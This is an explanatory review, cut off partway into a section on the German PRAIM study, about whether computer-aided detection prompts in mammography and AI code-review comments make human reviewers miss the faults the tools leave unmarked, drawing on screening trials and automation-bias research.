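# Do machine prompts make people miss the faults they leave unmarked? Evidence from mammography and code review

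## What a detection prompt does and how its cost is measured

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks places in an image where a fault, such as a cancer, may lie. Each mark is a prompt, which a person checks before deciding what to do. Radiologists have had CAD tools for mammograms, the breast X-rays used to screen for cancer, since 1998. Programmers now have similar tools, AI systems that comment on a proposed change to a program. A human reviewer can see these comments while reviewing the change. Both CAD tools and AI reviewers miss some real faults. Researchers disagree about whether people who have the prompts still find the faults these tools miss as often as they would have alone.

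### Reading a mammogram

A screening mammogram normally consists of four images, two views of each breast. A reader, usually a radiologist, searches them for signs such as masses and microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium) and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In the UK, two readers review each mammogram and a third person settles disagreements, as *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* explains. England's *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment*, updated in January 2026, describes a second stage of screening, in which recalled women have more imaging, a clinical examination and, where necessary, a needle biopsy. Most recalled women do not have cancer.

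Readers use CAD before deciding whether to recall a patient. *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues on the risks and benefits of these tools, describes a typical procedure. The reader interprets the mammogram as usual, switches on the tool, looks at a digitised copy marked with prompts, checks for anything overlooked, and revises the first assessment if that seems right. A prompt may be a circle or an outline that follows the edge of the suspicious region. It draws attention to a feature, and the reader must judge whether that feature looks like cancer. The 1998 label of one device warned users not to dismiss a suspicious finding merely because the device had not marked it.

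Most prompts are false alarms. One study of an older tool, R2 ImageChecker, found an average of 2.06 prompts per case. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026) reports 9.0 cancers found per 1,000 women screened in 2024/25. At those rates, a reader of 1,000 mammograms would see some 2,000 prompts and about nine cancers that screening can find. If the tool marks 80% of cancers, about two of those nine would have no prompt.

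### Reviewing a code change

In code review, a programmer submits a change and a colleague reads it before it joins the rest of the program. GitHub, a platform where many software teams keep their code, calls this submission a pull request. The reviewer reads a display of the change called a diff, named after the program diff. That program compares two files line by line and reports each group of lines that differ, according to GNU's *Comparing and Merging Files*. A hunk is a contiguous block of changed lines. In the format that GNU's *Unified Format* describes, three unchanged lines surround it by default for context. The reviewer moves from hunk to hunk, writes comments, and ends by approving the change or asking for corrections.

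An AI reviewer comments on the same diff. GitHub states that its reviewer, Copilot, usually takes less than 30 seconds and labels each comment as High, Medium or Low severity. People can reply to these comments, resolve them or hide them, as they would a colleague's. Microsoft's *Using Copilot as a reviewer in GitHub.com* lists missing type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects), formatting and potential bugs as examples of what Copilot may raise. A machine comment that points to a place in the code is a flag, the counterpart of a prompt on a mammogram, but it also names the supposed problem and often suggests a fix.

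GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a feature in September that includes in every review an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. Copilot can therefore reassure a reviewer in words, whereas the CAD tools described above can do so only by leaving a mammogram unmarked. Copilot's approval, however, does not count towards a team's required approvals unless an administrator allows it.

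### Three states of a real fault

*Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) sorts cancers by what the tool marked. A cancer is correctly marked if a prompt is on it, even if other prompts are on healthy tissue nearby. If the tool misses the cancer, it may place prompts elsewhere on the mammogram or place none.

Alberdi and colleagues use "unmarked" only for cancers on mammograms with no marks anywhere. For counting losses, it is handier to call any real fault without a prompt on it unmarked, whether or not there are prompts elsewhere. Whether an image has stray marks or none still matters for explaining a loss, since stray marks could draw a reader's attention to the wrong place, while the absence of marks could lead the reader to think there is nothing to find. In code review, Copilot may likewise flag the faulty lines,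 comment on the formatting of another file but leave the faulty hunk unflagged, or return no comments on a faulty change.

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, whether the machine gives an alert or not. The most important failure here is the omission error, in which a person does not act on a fault because the machine gave no alert.

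### Sensitivity, specificity and the threshold between them

Sensitivity is the share of real faults that a person or machine detects, and specificity is the share of fault-free cases that they correctly pass. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) points out that the two terms mean slightly different things for the reader and the tool. A reader detects a cancer by recalling the woman, whereas a tool detects it by putting a prompt on the right spot. A tool with 90% sensitivity therefore does not give its user 90% sensitivity, because the user can dismiss a correct prompt.

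A woman with cancer may be recalled because of some feature on her mammogram other than the cancer. In a handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues report that this was true of about 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer in data from one British trial. A study that records only "recalled" or "not recalled" will count these as detections.

Readers can trade specificity for sensitivity by lowering their decision threshold, the amount of suspicion they need before they report a fault. A reader who does this catches more cancers and recalls more healthy women, but is no better at telling the two apart. A rise in sensitivity after prompts are introduced may reflect only a lower threshold. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates CAD devices, recommends in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) that manufacturers base their main analysis on the receiver operating characteristic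 curve, which plots sensitivity against 1 minus specificity over a range of thresholds. Changing the threshold moves a reader along this curve, while better discrimination raises the curve.

Prevalence is the share of cases that contain a fault. In breast screening it is below 1%, so a trial with realistic prevalence would need a very large number of mammograms to include enough cancers. Most experimenters use test sets with much higher prevalence, and the FDA warns that this will probably change how readers perform.

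All of these measures require knowing where the faults are. For mammograms, that knowledge comes from a biopsy or, for normal cases, from a clear result at the next screening round. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between rounds after a negative screening, add some that the original readers may have missed. Code has no equivalent of a biopsy, so experimenters often insert known faults, called seeded faults.

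### When the prompts appear

Concurrent prompts are visible from the start of the reading, while second-reader prompts appear only after the person has completed an unaided reading. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) compares the two arrangements as ways of adding a backup component to a system. If the reader first searches alone and then gives every prompt the same care as their own findings, a cancer goes unnoticed only when the reader overlooks it and the tool fails to mark it. Concurrent prompts save labour but may bias the search from the start.

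In principle, second-reader prompts can only add detections, provided that readers never withdraw a recall because a prompt is missing. Alberdi and colleagues conjecture that prompts may still cause missed cancers under that condition, because a reader who expects prompts may decide at the first look not to recall a doubtful case that they would have recalled without the tool. If no prompt then appears, that decision stands, and a cancer can be missed even though the reader followed the procedure and never changed a decision.

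In code review, the order depends on the team. Copilot reviews a change so quickly that a colleague who opens it a minute later will usually find the flags already there, so in practice they are concurrent prompts.

### The accounting

Suppose that a tool marks a share *s* of the real faults and leaves the remaining share, 1 − *s*, unmarked. With prompts, people detect a share *m* of the marked faults and a share *u* of the unmarked ones. Without prompts, they detect a share h_m of those same marked faults and a share h_u of those same unmarked faults. Total sensitivity is then:

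- with prompts: s·m + (1 − s)·u
- without prompts: s·h_m + (1 − s)·h_u

The first line is a formula from Strigini and colleagues turned round, since they add up the reader's misses when the tool succeeds and when it fails, and detections are what remains. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the net effect of the prompts, which is positive only if

**s(m − h_m) > (1 − s)(h_u − u)**

The left side is the gain on marked faults and the right side is the loss on unmarked ones, each weighted by how common those faults are. If a tool marks 80% of faults, a gain of one percentage point in detecting marked faults offsets a loss of four points on unmarked ones. If it marks 90%, the same gain offsets a loss of nine points. A sensitive tool can therefore make people much worse at finding the few faults it misses and still increase the total number they find.

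Here is an invented case with 1,000 cancers, of which the tool marks 800.

| | Marked (800) | Unmarked (200) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found without prompts | 680 (85%) | 100 (50%) | 780 (78%) |
| Found with prompts | 720 (90%) | 60 (30%) | 780 (78%) |
| Change | +40 | −40 | 0 |

Both sides of the inequality come to 0.04, so the prompts don't change the total number of cancers found. Small changes in the inputs would make the prompts helpful or harmful overall. If detection of the unmarked cancers fell only to 40%, readers would find 800 cancers with prompts, a net gain of 20. If the tool marked only 700 cancers and the four detection rates stayed as they are in the table, readers would find 35 more of the marked cancers but miss 60 more of the unmarked ones, a net loss of 25.

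It also matters which faults the tool marks. Strigini and colleagues give an invented example in which nine cancers in ten are easy. Cutting the tool's misses on the easy cancers to a tenth lowers the readers' overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same cut on the difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%, because a correct prompt makes a large difference to the reader on those cancers. They add that *m* and *u* may change when a tool improves, since readers who come to trust it more may search less carefully.

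The inequality leaves out false alarms, so a full assessment must also include any change in specificity. It gives every fault equal weight, which a screening programme or a software team may not want.

### Comparing like with like

Forty women would have gained a detection and forty others would have lost one, but average sensitivity would be 78% in both rows of the table. Researchers who looked only at that average might conclude that readers had ignored the prompts. Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed a British trial that had found no significant average effect, and found that benefits on some cancers and harm on others had roughly cancelled out. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) warn in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* that common assessment methods may miss the ways in which computer aids make decisions worse.

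The difference between how often readers find marked and unmarked faults overstates how much prompts make them miss. In the table, readers with prompts find 90% of the marked cancers and 30% of the unmarked ones, a gap of 60 points. Readers without prompts find 85% and 50% of the same two groups, a gap of 35 points, because the cancers that the software missed were harder for people too. Prompts therefore widened the gap by 25 points, of which five are a gain on the marked cancers and 20 are a loss on the unmarked ones.

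Real readers show the same pattern. Alberdi and colleagues had one group read a set of mammograms without prompts. The group made the right decision in 90% of readings of cancers the tool had marked correctly, 66% of readings of cancers it had missed while marking other places, and 46% of readings of cancers on mammograms it had not marked at all. These readers never saw the tool's output, so it cannot have caused the differences.

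Researchers should compare *u* with h_u on the same faults. To do this, they can run the software on every image beforehand, then sort the unaided readings by marks that the readers never saw. The FDA recommends using the same population of cases, ideally the same cases, in every arm of a study, and leaving at least four weeks between two readings of a case so that readers do not remember it. A study of second-reader prompts can also do both readings in one session, using the reader's first look as the unaided reading. This is convenient, but if readers look less carefully the first time because they expect prompts, h_u will be too low and the study will underestimate the loss.

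Researchers disagree about how large the gain and the loss are in practice. Alberdi and colleagues hold that prompts make people miss some unmarked faults that they would have found unaided. Others hold that the gain outweighs the loss, and can cite results such as Yee (2008), *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading*. A third view is that the loss depends on how prompts are presented, which fits the FDA's advice that clinical performance may vary with the timing, appearance and number of the marks.

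## The view that prompts make readers miss unmarked cancers

The main proponents of this view are Eugenio Alberdi, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini, who studied software reliability at City University in London, and their colleague Peter Ayton, a psychologist. They treat the reader and the tool as two components of one system and ask how often the reader fails on cases where the tool has already failed. In their view, readers may take a missing prompt as a sign that nothing is wrong, which makes unmarked cancers the most likely to be missed.

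### A trial with no average effect

Their evidence starts with a British trial that another team conducted. *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (Taylor, Champness and colleagues, 2005) describes how 50 readers from five English screening centres used R2 ImageChecker. Thirty were radiologists, 15 were radiographers and five were breast clinicians. One aim was to find out whether a less qualified reader with CAD could replace a radiologist as the second reader.

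The readers judged 180 cases, including 60 cancers. Screening had found 40 of the cancers. The other 20 were interval cancers that a panel of radiologists, after reviewing the films, decided the original readers had missed. Each reader went through all 180 cases twice, once with prompts and once without, in random order and at least a week apart. The films hung on a viewing roller and the prompts appeared on a paper copy. Readers were told to look at the films as usual before turning to the prompts.

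Taylor and colleagues found no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity. They then ran a second study with 35 readers, using cases that favoured the tool. Each of the 44 cancers in the set had previously been missed by a reader, and the team favoured cancers that the tool had marked. Sensitivity rose from 78% to 81%, just short of statistical significance. Taylor and colleagues suggested that the tool gave too many false alarms and marked too few of the subtle cancers, and that readers might use prompts better with more practice.

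### Gains and losses inside the average

Alberdi and colleagues obtained the trial's raw data to check whether readers had ignored the prompts. They separated the 45 cancers the tool had marked correctly from the 15 it had not, and compared the same readers' decisions on each group with and without prompts.

| Share of cancers recalled | Correctly marked (45) | Not correctly marked (15) | All (60) |
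|---|---|---|---|
| Without prompts | 86.0% | 42.9% | 75.3% |
| With prompts | 87.6% | 40.6% | 75.8% |
| Change (points) | +1.6 | −2.3 | +0.5 |

Both changes are in the directions the view predicts, but they are small and neither is significant. Because the tool marked three quarters of these cancers, the gain slightly outweighed the loss.

Alberdi and colleagues then looked only at the cases where a reader's two decisions about a cancer differed. For cancers without a correct prompt, the decision made with CAD was worse 89 times and better 73 times. For correctly marked cancers, it was worse 113 times and better 147 times. The odds of a change for the worse were 1.58 times as high when the tool had missed the cancer (p = 0.027). This is good evidence that the prompts influenced readers, but weaker evidence that CAD made their decisions on unmarked cancers worse, since an improvement on marked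 cancers alone could produce an odds ratio above 1. The test also treats the 422 changed decisions as independent, although they come from only 50 readers and 60 cancers.

The error rate changed significantly only for normal mammograms without any prompts. Readers falsely recalled 15.5% of these when reading unaided and 9.7% with CAD. A blank printout seems to have reassured them. That helped healthy women, but the same reassurance about an unmarked cancer would lead readers to miss it.

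Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, analysed the paper forms on which the trial's readers had marked each feature that concerned them, instead of the recall decisions. They left out the 14 cancers that every reader had recalled both with and without prompts. An expert radiologist had identified 82 cancer features in the remaining 45 cancers, and the tool had correctly marked 48 of them. With prompts, readers marked those 48 features 1.6 percentage points more often than without, and the other 34 features 4.7 points less often. Both changes were significant, and the loss was at least 1.9 points at the 95% confidence bound. The results were similar when the team counted only features that a reader rated suspicious enough to justify a recall, with a gain of 2.0 points and a loss of 3.7.

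This is the trial's strongest support for the view. The same people looked at the same features in both conditions, and the order of the conditions was random. Here the loss also exceeded the gain by about one point over all 82 features, though that net difference is not significant. Alberdi and colleagues describe the analysis as preliminary and note that they relied on one radiologist to locate the cancers.

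### The 2004 follow-up

Fifteen cancers were too few to show in detail what readers do when the tool fails. In 2004 Alberdi and colleagues reported a follow-up with 60 new cases they had selected from the manufacturer's archive, 30 of them cancers. The tool had missed 20 of the cancers, with prompts only in the wrong places on 11 and no prompts on nine.

They otherwise made the set resemble those in the trial, so that readers would think it was a continuation. It had the same number of cases, a similar rate of false prompts and nearly as many correctly marked cancers. Twenty readers from the trial read it once, with CAD.

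At this stage the team only wanted to estimate how often a reader errs when the tool has erred, and did not plan to compare readers with and without prompts. But the readers recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% when the trial's readers had used CAD. To find out whether the tool had misled them or these cancers were too hard for anyone, the team gave the same 60 cases to 19 other readers, without CAD. This group recalled 68% of the cancers, significantly more than the first group (p < 0.001).

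| Correct decisions on cancers | Correctly marked (10) | Marked elsewhere (11) | No marks (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 readers with CAD | 81% | 53% | 21% |
| 19 readers without CAD | 90% | 66% | 46% |
| Difference (points) | −9 | −13 | −25 |

The differences are statistically significant in the second and third columns but not in the first. With CAD, at least 18 of the 20 readers failed to recall seven of the nine unmarked cancers.

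Both explanations were partly right. Six senior readers from the unaided group looked at the 30 cancers again, this time knowing where each one was. They reported that some were invisible even under a magnifying glass, and the team classed six as probably undetectable on a mammogram. Four of the six had no marks and two had marks elsewhere. Excluding those six, sensitivity was 61% with CAD and 73% without it. For the remaining cancers, it was 33% with CAD and 54% without it when there were no marks, and 55% and 67% when there were marks elsewhere. Both differences were still significant.

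The 21-point gap that remains for cancers with no marks comes from five mammograms. The average reader recalled about 1.7 of the five with CAD and 2.7 without. The statistical tests compare readers, so they provide some evidence that other readers would have behaved similarly on these five cancers, but much weaker evidence that the gap would be as large on five others.

### How much of the gap is due to the missing prompts

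Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they thought of the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The readers with CAD may have been worse at reading mammograms, or more reluctant to recall anyone. The first column of the table gives some reason to suspect this, because the CAD group did nine points worse on the cancers with correct prompts, and a correct prompt should not make a cancer harder to find.

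If those nine points measure a general difference between the groups, they should be subtracted from the other gaps too. That leaves 16 of the 25 points for cancers with no marks and four of the 13 for cancers marked elsewhere. Excluding the six invisible cancers reduces these remainders to 12 points and three.

Percentage points may also be the wrong scale for this subtraction, because a small difference in skill or caution changes recall rates little for cancers that nearly everyone recalls and much more for those that divide readers. Odds allow for this. On correctly marked cancers, the CAD group's odds of a correct decision were 81 to 19, a little under half the other group's 90 to 10. If its odds were lower by the same factor on every cancer, the CAD group would have recalled about 29% of the cancers with no marks, but it recalled 21%. With the six invisible cancers removed, the expected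 figure is 36% and the actual one 33%. On this scale, the missing prompts explain little of the gap between the groups, and they explain none of it for cancers where the marks were elsewhere.

The CAD group also recalled fewer healthy women (10% against 14%), although the difference was not significant. No CAD reader recalled either of two cancers that were later judged invisible, but six unaided readers recalled one and four recalled the other, presumably because of something else on the films. All of these results are consistent with the CAD group having a higher decision threshold.

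There are reasons not to subtract the nine points in full. They come from only ten cancers and could be due to chance. The CAD group had 12 radiologists and the other group had six, which gives little reason to think the CAD group was less skilled, though Taylor and colleagues had found no significant difference between the professions. Most importantly, the prompts themselves may have raised the readers' threshold, as Alberdi and colleagues conjecture in their handbook chapter. Subtracting the nine points would then hide part of the harm. A signal-detection reanalysis of the 2004 figures can help separate a change of threshold from a loss of discrimination, but it cannot show what caused the change.

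### What the readers expected of the tool

Critics can also object that the follow-up experiment misled the readers about how often the tool missed cancers. It had missed between 27% and 35% of the cancers in the trial's three sets of cases, but it missed two thirds in the follow-up, and nobody told the readers. In each earlier set, the tool left no marks on one or two mammograms with cancer and six to 11 normal ones. In the new set, it left no marks on nine with cancer and 18 normal ones. A third of the mammograms without marks therefore had cancer, a far larger share than the readers' experience with the tool would have led them to expect.

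The readers do not seem to have noticed. Only ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four of the ten thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought its prompts had been more useful than in the trial because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

Alberdi and colleagues answer that they deliberately gave readers no warning, because a warning would have changed the behaviour they wanted to observe. They also point out that the high proportion of cancers in the set cannot explain the difference between the groups, because both groups read the same cases. This argument doesn't apply to the high proportion of CAD misses, which could affect only the readers who saw the prompts. They concede that these readers may adjust to the number of misses they expect, and that the effect could be an artefact of the experiment. They claim to have found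 a mechanism that may also operate in clinics, but they don't offer the 25 points as an estimate of its size there.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making*, do not accuse the readers of carelessness. They call reliance on missing prompts arguably rational, since "unprompted cases are nearly always normal". When a tool puts prompts on most normal mammograms, another prompt gives the reader little information, but a mammogram without any stands out. A reader who treats unprompted mammograms as normal will usually be right, but will be wrong on the few difficult cancers that the tool has missed. The team doubts that a warning on the label can stop people from using this kind of information.

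They list several differences between their experiments and ordinary screening. Readers in a clinic can consult earlier mammograms and medical records, and may discuss a case with the second reader. Over months of use they can also learn what kinds of cancer the tool tends to miss. All of these could reduce the loss. But mammograms without prompts are even more reassuring in a clinic than in the trial, because so few women who attend screening have cancer.

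Other researchers' results are mixed. The handbook chapter cites a study by Taplin and colleagues in which 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD. When using CAD, the radiologists were less likely to identify visible cancers that it had not marked. But Gilbert, McGee and colleagues (2005), in *The Effect of CAD Prompts on Reader Behaviour*, evaluated the same make of tool in the UK screening programme and concluded that the radiologist "was not adversely influenced when CAD did not prompt an abnormality".

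### Which readers lose

In 2013, Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed the data from the British trial to find out in which cases prompts might help and in which they might hinder. They gave each cancer a difficulty, *d*, equal to the share of readers who missed it without prompts. They gave each reader a discriminating ability, *a*, equal to sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, both measured without prompts. A reader who recalls women with and without cancer at the same rate has an ability of 0, and a perfect reader has an ability of 1. The 50 readers' abilities ranged from 0.37 to 0.76.

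They then used logistic regression to estimate the probability that a reader of ability *a* recalls a cancer of difficulty *d*, once from the readings with prompts and once from those without. The estimated impact of CAD is the difference between the two:

**impact(d, a) = p_with(d, a) − p_without(d, a)**

They used a stepwise procedure to choose the form of the equations, adding terms one at a time and keeping only those that improved the fit by more than a set penalty.

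Povyakalo and colleagues divided the readers and the cancers where a plot of the estimated impact suggested. They separated the six more discriminating readers, whose ability was at least 0.65, from the other 44, and the 15 difficult cancers, each missed by at least half of the readers, from the other 45. They then analysed the raw decisions in these groups. With CAD, the 44 less discriminating readers' sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the six more discriminating readers' sensitivity on the 15 difficult cancers fell by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7).

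Each of the 44 readers gained less than one extra cancer out of 45, while each of the six lost about two out of 15. Unaided, the six had recalled 40% of the difficult cancers and the others 29%, so the loss was enough to erase their advantage. Over the whole trial, though, the gain was about 32 detections and the loss about 13, because so few readers were in the group that lost. In a screening service with a larger share of highly discriminating readers or difficult cancers, the losses could outweigh the gains.

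Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. They drew the boundaries after seeing where the effects lay and then measured the effects in the same data, which tends to exaggerate them. They also selected the six readers by their unaided results, so some of the six probably had a lucky session without prompts and would have done worse in any second session. The team considers this explanation unlikely because ability was not significantly correlated with sensitivity in the unaided readings, but a p-value of 0.08 from 50 readers does little to rule it out. Their 2008 study of individual features is more convincing on this point because it measured ability over both sessions, and it too found signs of harm among the most effective 10–20% of readers.

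It is less clear that missing prompts caused this harm. The tool had marked only about a quarter of the difficult cancers, which fits the team's explanation. But when they repeated the comparison separately for correctly and incorrectly marked cancers, they found no significant effect in either group. In the 2008 study, the harm to the best readers occurred on features the tool had marked correctly. The team suggests that prompts may distract such readers, or that after many false alarms a prompt on a borderline feature makes them less suspicious of it. The 2013 result is stronger evidence that CAD can hinder good readers than that prompts make readers miss unmarked cancers.

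### Wrong output from modern AI

These studies all used the same tool from around 2000. More recent experiments have tested how radiologists respond to errors by newer AI systems, which often give an assessment as well as marking a location. Most of these experiments don't measure how often radiologists miss unmarked cancers.

In the best-known study, published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that guides what happens to the patient next. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, inexperienced readers chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was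 wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

The experiment measured agreement with wrong advice. A reader could make an error by choosing a neighbouring category without missing a cancer, and the system always offered a suggestion, so readers never had to judge what the absence of one meant. The experiment also compared mammograms that had right suggestions with different mammograms that had wrong ones, so it cannot show how the same readers would have rated the same images unaided.

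AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study by Pesapane and colleagues (2026) in which six breast radiologists read 200 examinations three times, at least a month apart. They read first without AI, then with AI advice, and finally with AI advice plus heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the advice. In 30% of the examinations, the researchers had secretly shifted the AI's recommendation by one category. When the advice appeared before the radiologists had decided, they followed the altered recommendation in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When it appeared afterwards, they changed a correct first decision to match the altered recommendation in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

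The second figure matters for second-reader prompts because reading the cases independently first gave little protection in this experiment. With heatmaps, both rates fell by about half, to 17.8% and 17.2%, but the readers were seeing the same cases for the third time. AuntMinnieEurope notes that half of the examinations showed cancer and that the AI was wrong far more often than a working system would be, so the rates do not apply to screening. Like Dratsch and colleagues, the team measured agreement with wrong advice and did not count the unmarked cancers that readers missed.

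Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, measured how often readers missed cancers that an AI had left unmarked. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and then read them again six weeks later with Lunit, a commercial AI system. The set contained 40 cancers, of which the AI had missed 14. On those 14, median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI, or from about ten cancers found to between five and six. The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes, which bears on how they missed the cancers.

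The fall is larger than the one in 2004, and the same people read the same cancers in both conditions, so a difference between groups cannot explain it. But all ten readers did the unaided round first. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that they had little experience using AI and that the study tested only one company's software. The readers also recalled fewer healthy women whose mammograms carried false prompts, which raised their specificity on those cases from 21% to 39%. As in 2004, they recalled fewer women both with and without cancer, which could reflect a higher threshold for recall in the second round as well as trust in the AI.

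A group that read the cases twice without AI would have shown how much of the fall in sensitivity came from reading them a second time. Taylor and colleagues randomised the order of their sessions to deal with this problem. In their trial, which used an older tool and a different mix of cancers, sensitivity on the cancers without a correct prompt fell by 2.3 points, compared with 32 in this study.

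## The view that prompts find more cancers than they cause readers to miss

People who favour prompts argue that a 32-point fall in the detection of unmarked cancers does not justify switching the software off. They say the figure covers only the cases in which the tool has failed, and that reader experiments include far more of those than a clinic would see. They argue that what matters to women who attend screening is the total number of cancers found, which can rise even if readers miss more of the unmarked ones.

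### Two detectors with different blind spots

In the invented case of 1,000 cancers, unaided readers miss 220, and the tool marks 120 of those. A reader who searched as carefully as before and also acted on every correct prompt would find 900 cancers instead of 780. The other 100 are missed by both, partly because some cancers are hard for both to detect. If the reader's misses were independent of the tool's, the two together would miss only 44.

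With the same numbers, a reader who acted on every correct prompt but never found an unmarked cancer would still find 800 cancers, 20 more than without the tool. Depending completely on a tool raises detection whenever the tool is more sensitive than the reader, although it may also cause many more false alarms. Nobody could have worked this way with the CAD of the 2000s, because nearly all of its prompts were on healthy tissue.

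Newer software comes closer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. The system detected 54.1% of cancers with a specificity of 94.3%, and the first human reader detected 43.7% with a specificity of 95.2%. Both sensitivities look low because the follow-up lasted 39 months, long enough for many later cancers to count as missed. The system also detected a quarter of the interval cancers. The test shows that software and people miss different cancers, but it doesn't show how prompts affect readers, because the original readers never saw the system's output.

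In Dembrower and colleagues' ScreenTrustCAD study, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* summarises, two radiologists read each mammogram in real screening without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a set limit, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had picked it out. This arrangement did better than conventional reading. The radiologists could not come to rely on prompts they never saw, so the study supports the basic argument for a second detector. It does not show how much of the benefit remains when readers can see the AI's output.

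### One reader with CAD against two readers

The best clinical evidence for older CAD comes from the English CADET II trial, which Gilbert and colleagues reported in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). They assigned 31,057 women at three centres to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in a ratio of 1:1:28. Nearly all the women's mammograms were therefore read both ways, so the team could compare the two methods on the same mammograms.

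NEJM Clinician reports that screening found 227 cancers among the 28,204 women in that main group. Double reading found 199 of them and single reading with CAD found 198. Single reading with CAD led to the recall of 3.9% of women, compared with 3.4% for double reading, a significant difference of roughly 150 recalls.

The two methods found nearly the same number of cancers, but not all the same ones. The 227 are the cancers that at least one method found, so both methods must have found 170, double reading alone 29, and the reader with CAD alone 28. Cardiovascular Business' *Radiology*, on a follow-up analysis of the trial, likewise reports that each method caught cancers the other missed. Some of the 29 may be cancers that CAD left unmarked and a second person noticed, but the reader with CAD found almost as many that double reading missed.

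CADET II had no group with one unaided reader, so it did not measure how prompts affect a reader. Supporters have to infer the effect from other research. Cardiovascular Business reports that a second human reader increases detection by 4% to 13%. If one reader with CAD matches two readers, CAD presumably adds about as much as the second reader does. This inference is reasonable, but it assumes that the trial's single readers were no better than usual. The trial's 87% sensitivity also leaves out every cancer that both methods missed.

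### CAD in American clinics

In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, researchers could compare reading with and without CAD directly. The results disappointed CAD's supporters. Joshua Fenton and colleagues studied data on more than 222,000 women at 43 facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002. AuntMinnie covered the study in 2007 in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*.

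Seven of the facilities installed CAD during the study. Their sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, not a significant change, while specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. They recalled 13.2% of women, up from 10.1%, and performed about 20% more biopsies per 1,000 mammograms. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20. Across all 43 facilities, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it, where 1 is perfect discrimination. Fenton's team estimated that CAD led to about 157 additional recalls for each additional cancer found.

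These figures suggest that readers lowered their threshold, which produced many more false alarms and little, if any, gain in sensitivity. They do not show that readers missed more cancers.

Supporters replied that the seven facilities saw only 156 cancers after installing CAD, so their true sensitivity could have been anywhere from 77% to 89%. They also argued that readers may have needed time to learn to use the prompts, although the results were similar when Fenton's team left out each facility's first three months. In an editorial that MDedge quotes, Ferris Hall pointed out that screening mammography had gone through two to three decades of controversy before anyone proved that it saves lives. Matthew Gromet, a radiologist in North Carolina, compared single reading without CAD, single reading with CAD and double reading at his large practice. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves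 mammography's sensitivity* reports that CAD helped the single reader find more cancers.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015) weakened the case for CAD with a larger study of digital mammograms, which had by then largely replaced film. *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, 2015) reports that the data came from 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. They read 495,818 mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without it, according to The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography*. Sensitivity, specificity and the overall cancer detection rate did not differ. Radiologists with CAD did find more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that has not spread beyond the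 milk ducts and may never do so.

One of the study's results fits the opposing view better. England and Jiang (2015), in *Computer-aided detection not associated with improved accuracy in digital screening mammography*, note that radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD were less sensitive when they used it. Comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill between them. But the mammograms were not randomly assigned to be read with or without CAD, and the analysis did not separate marked cancers from unmarked ones.

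In a commentary on the 2015 study, quoted by Claire Pillar of HealthManagement.org, Fenton suggested that better digital images might have "swamped" any benefit from CAD that earlier studies could have detected. He still concluded that insurers should stop paying for it. A single reader using the tools of that period could match a pair of readers in an English trial, but American clinics using them found no more cancers overall. The current case for prompts depends on newer software.

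### PRAIM: AI as an option for two readers

The German PRAIM study, the largest of the recent ones, followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and each chose, case by case, whether to use a viewer with AI. A woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists used that viewer. Vara, which makes the software, employed some of the authors.

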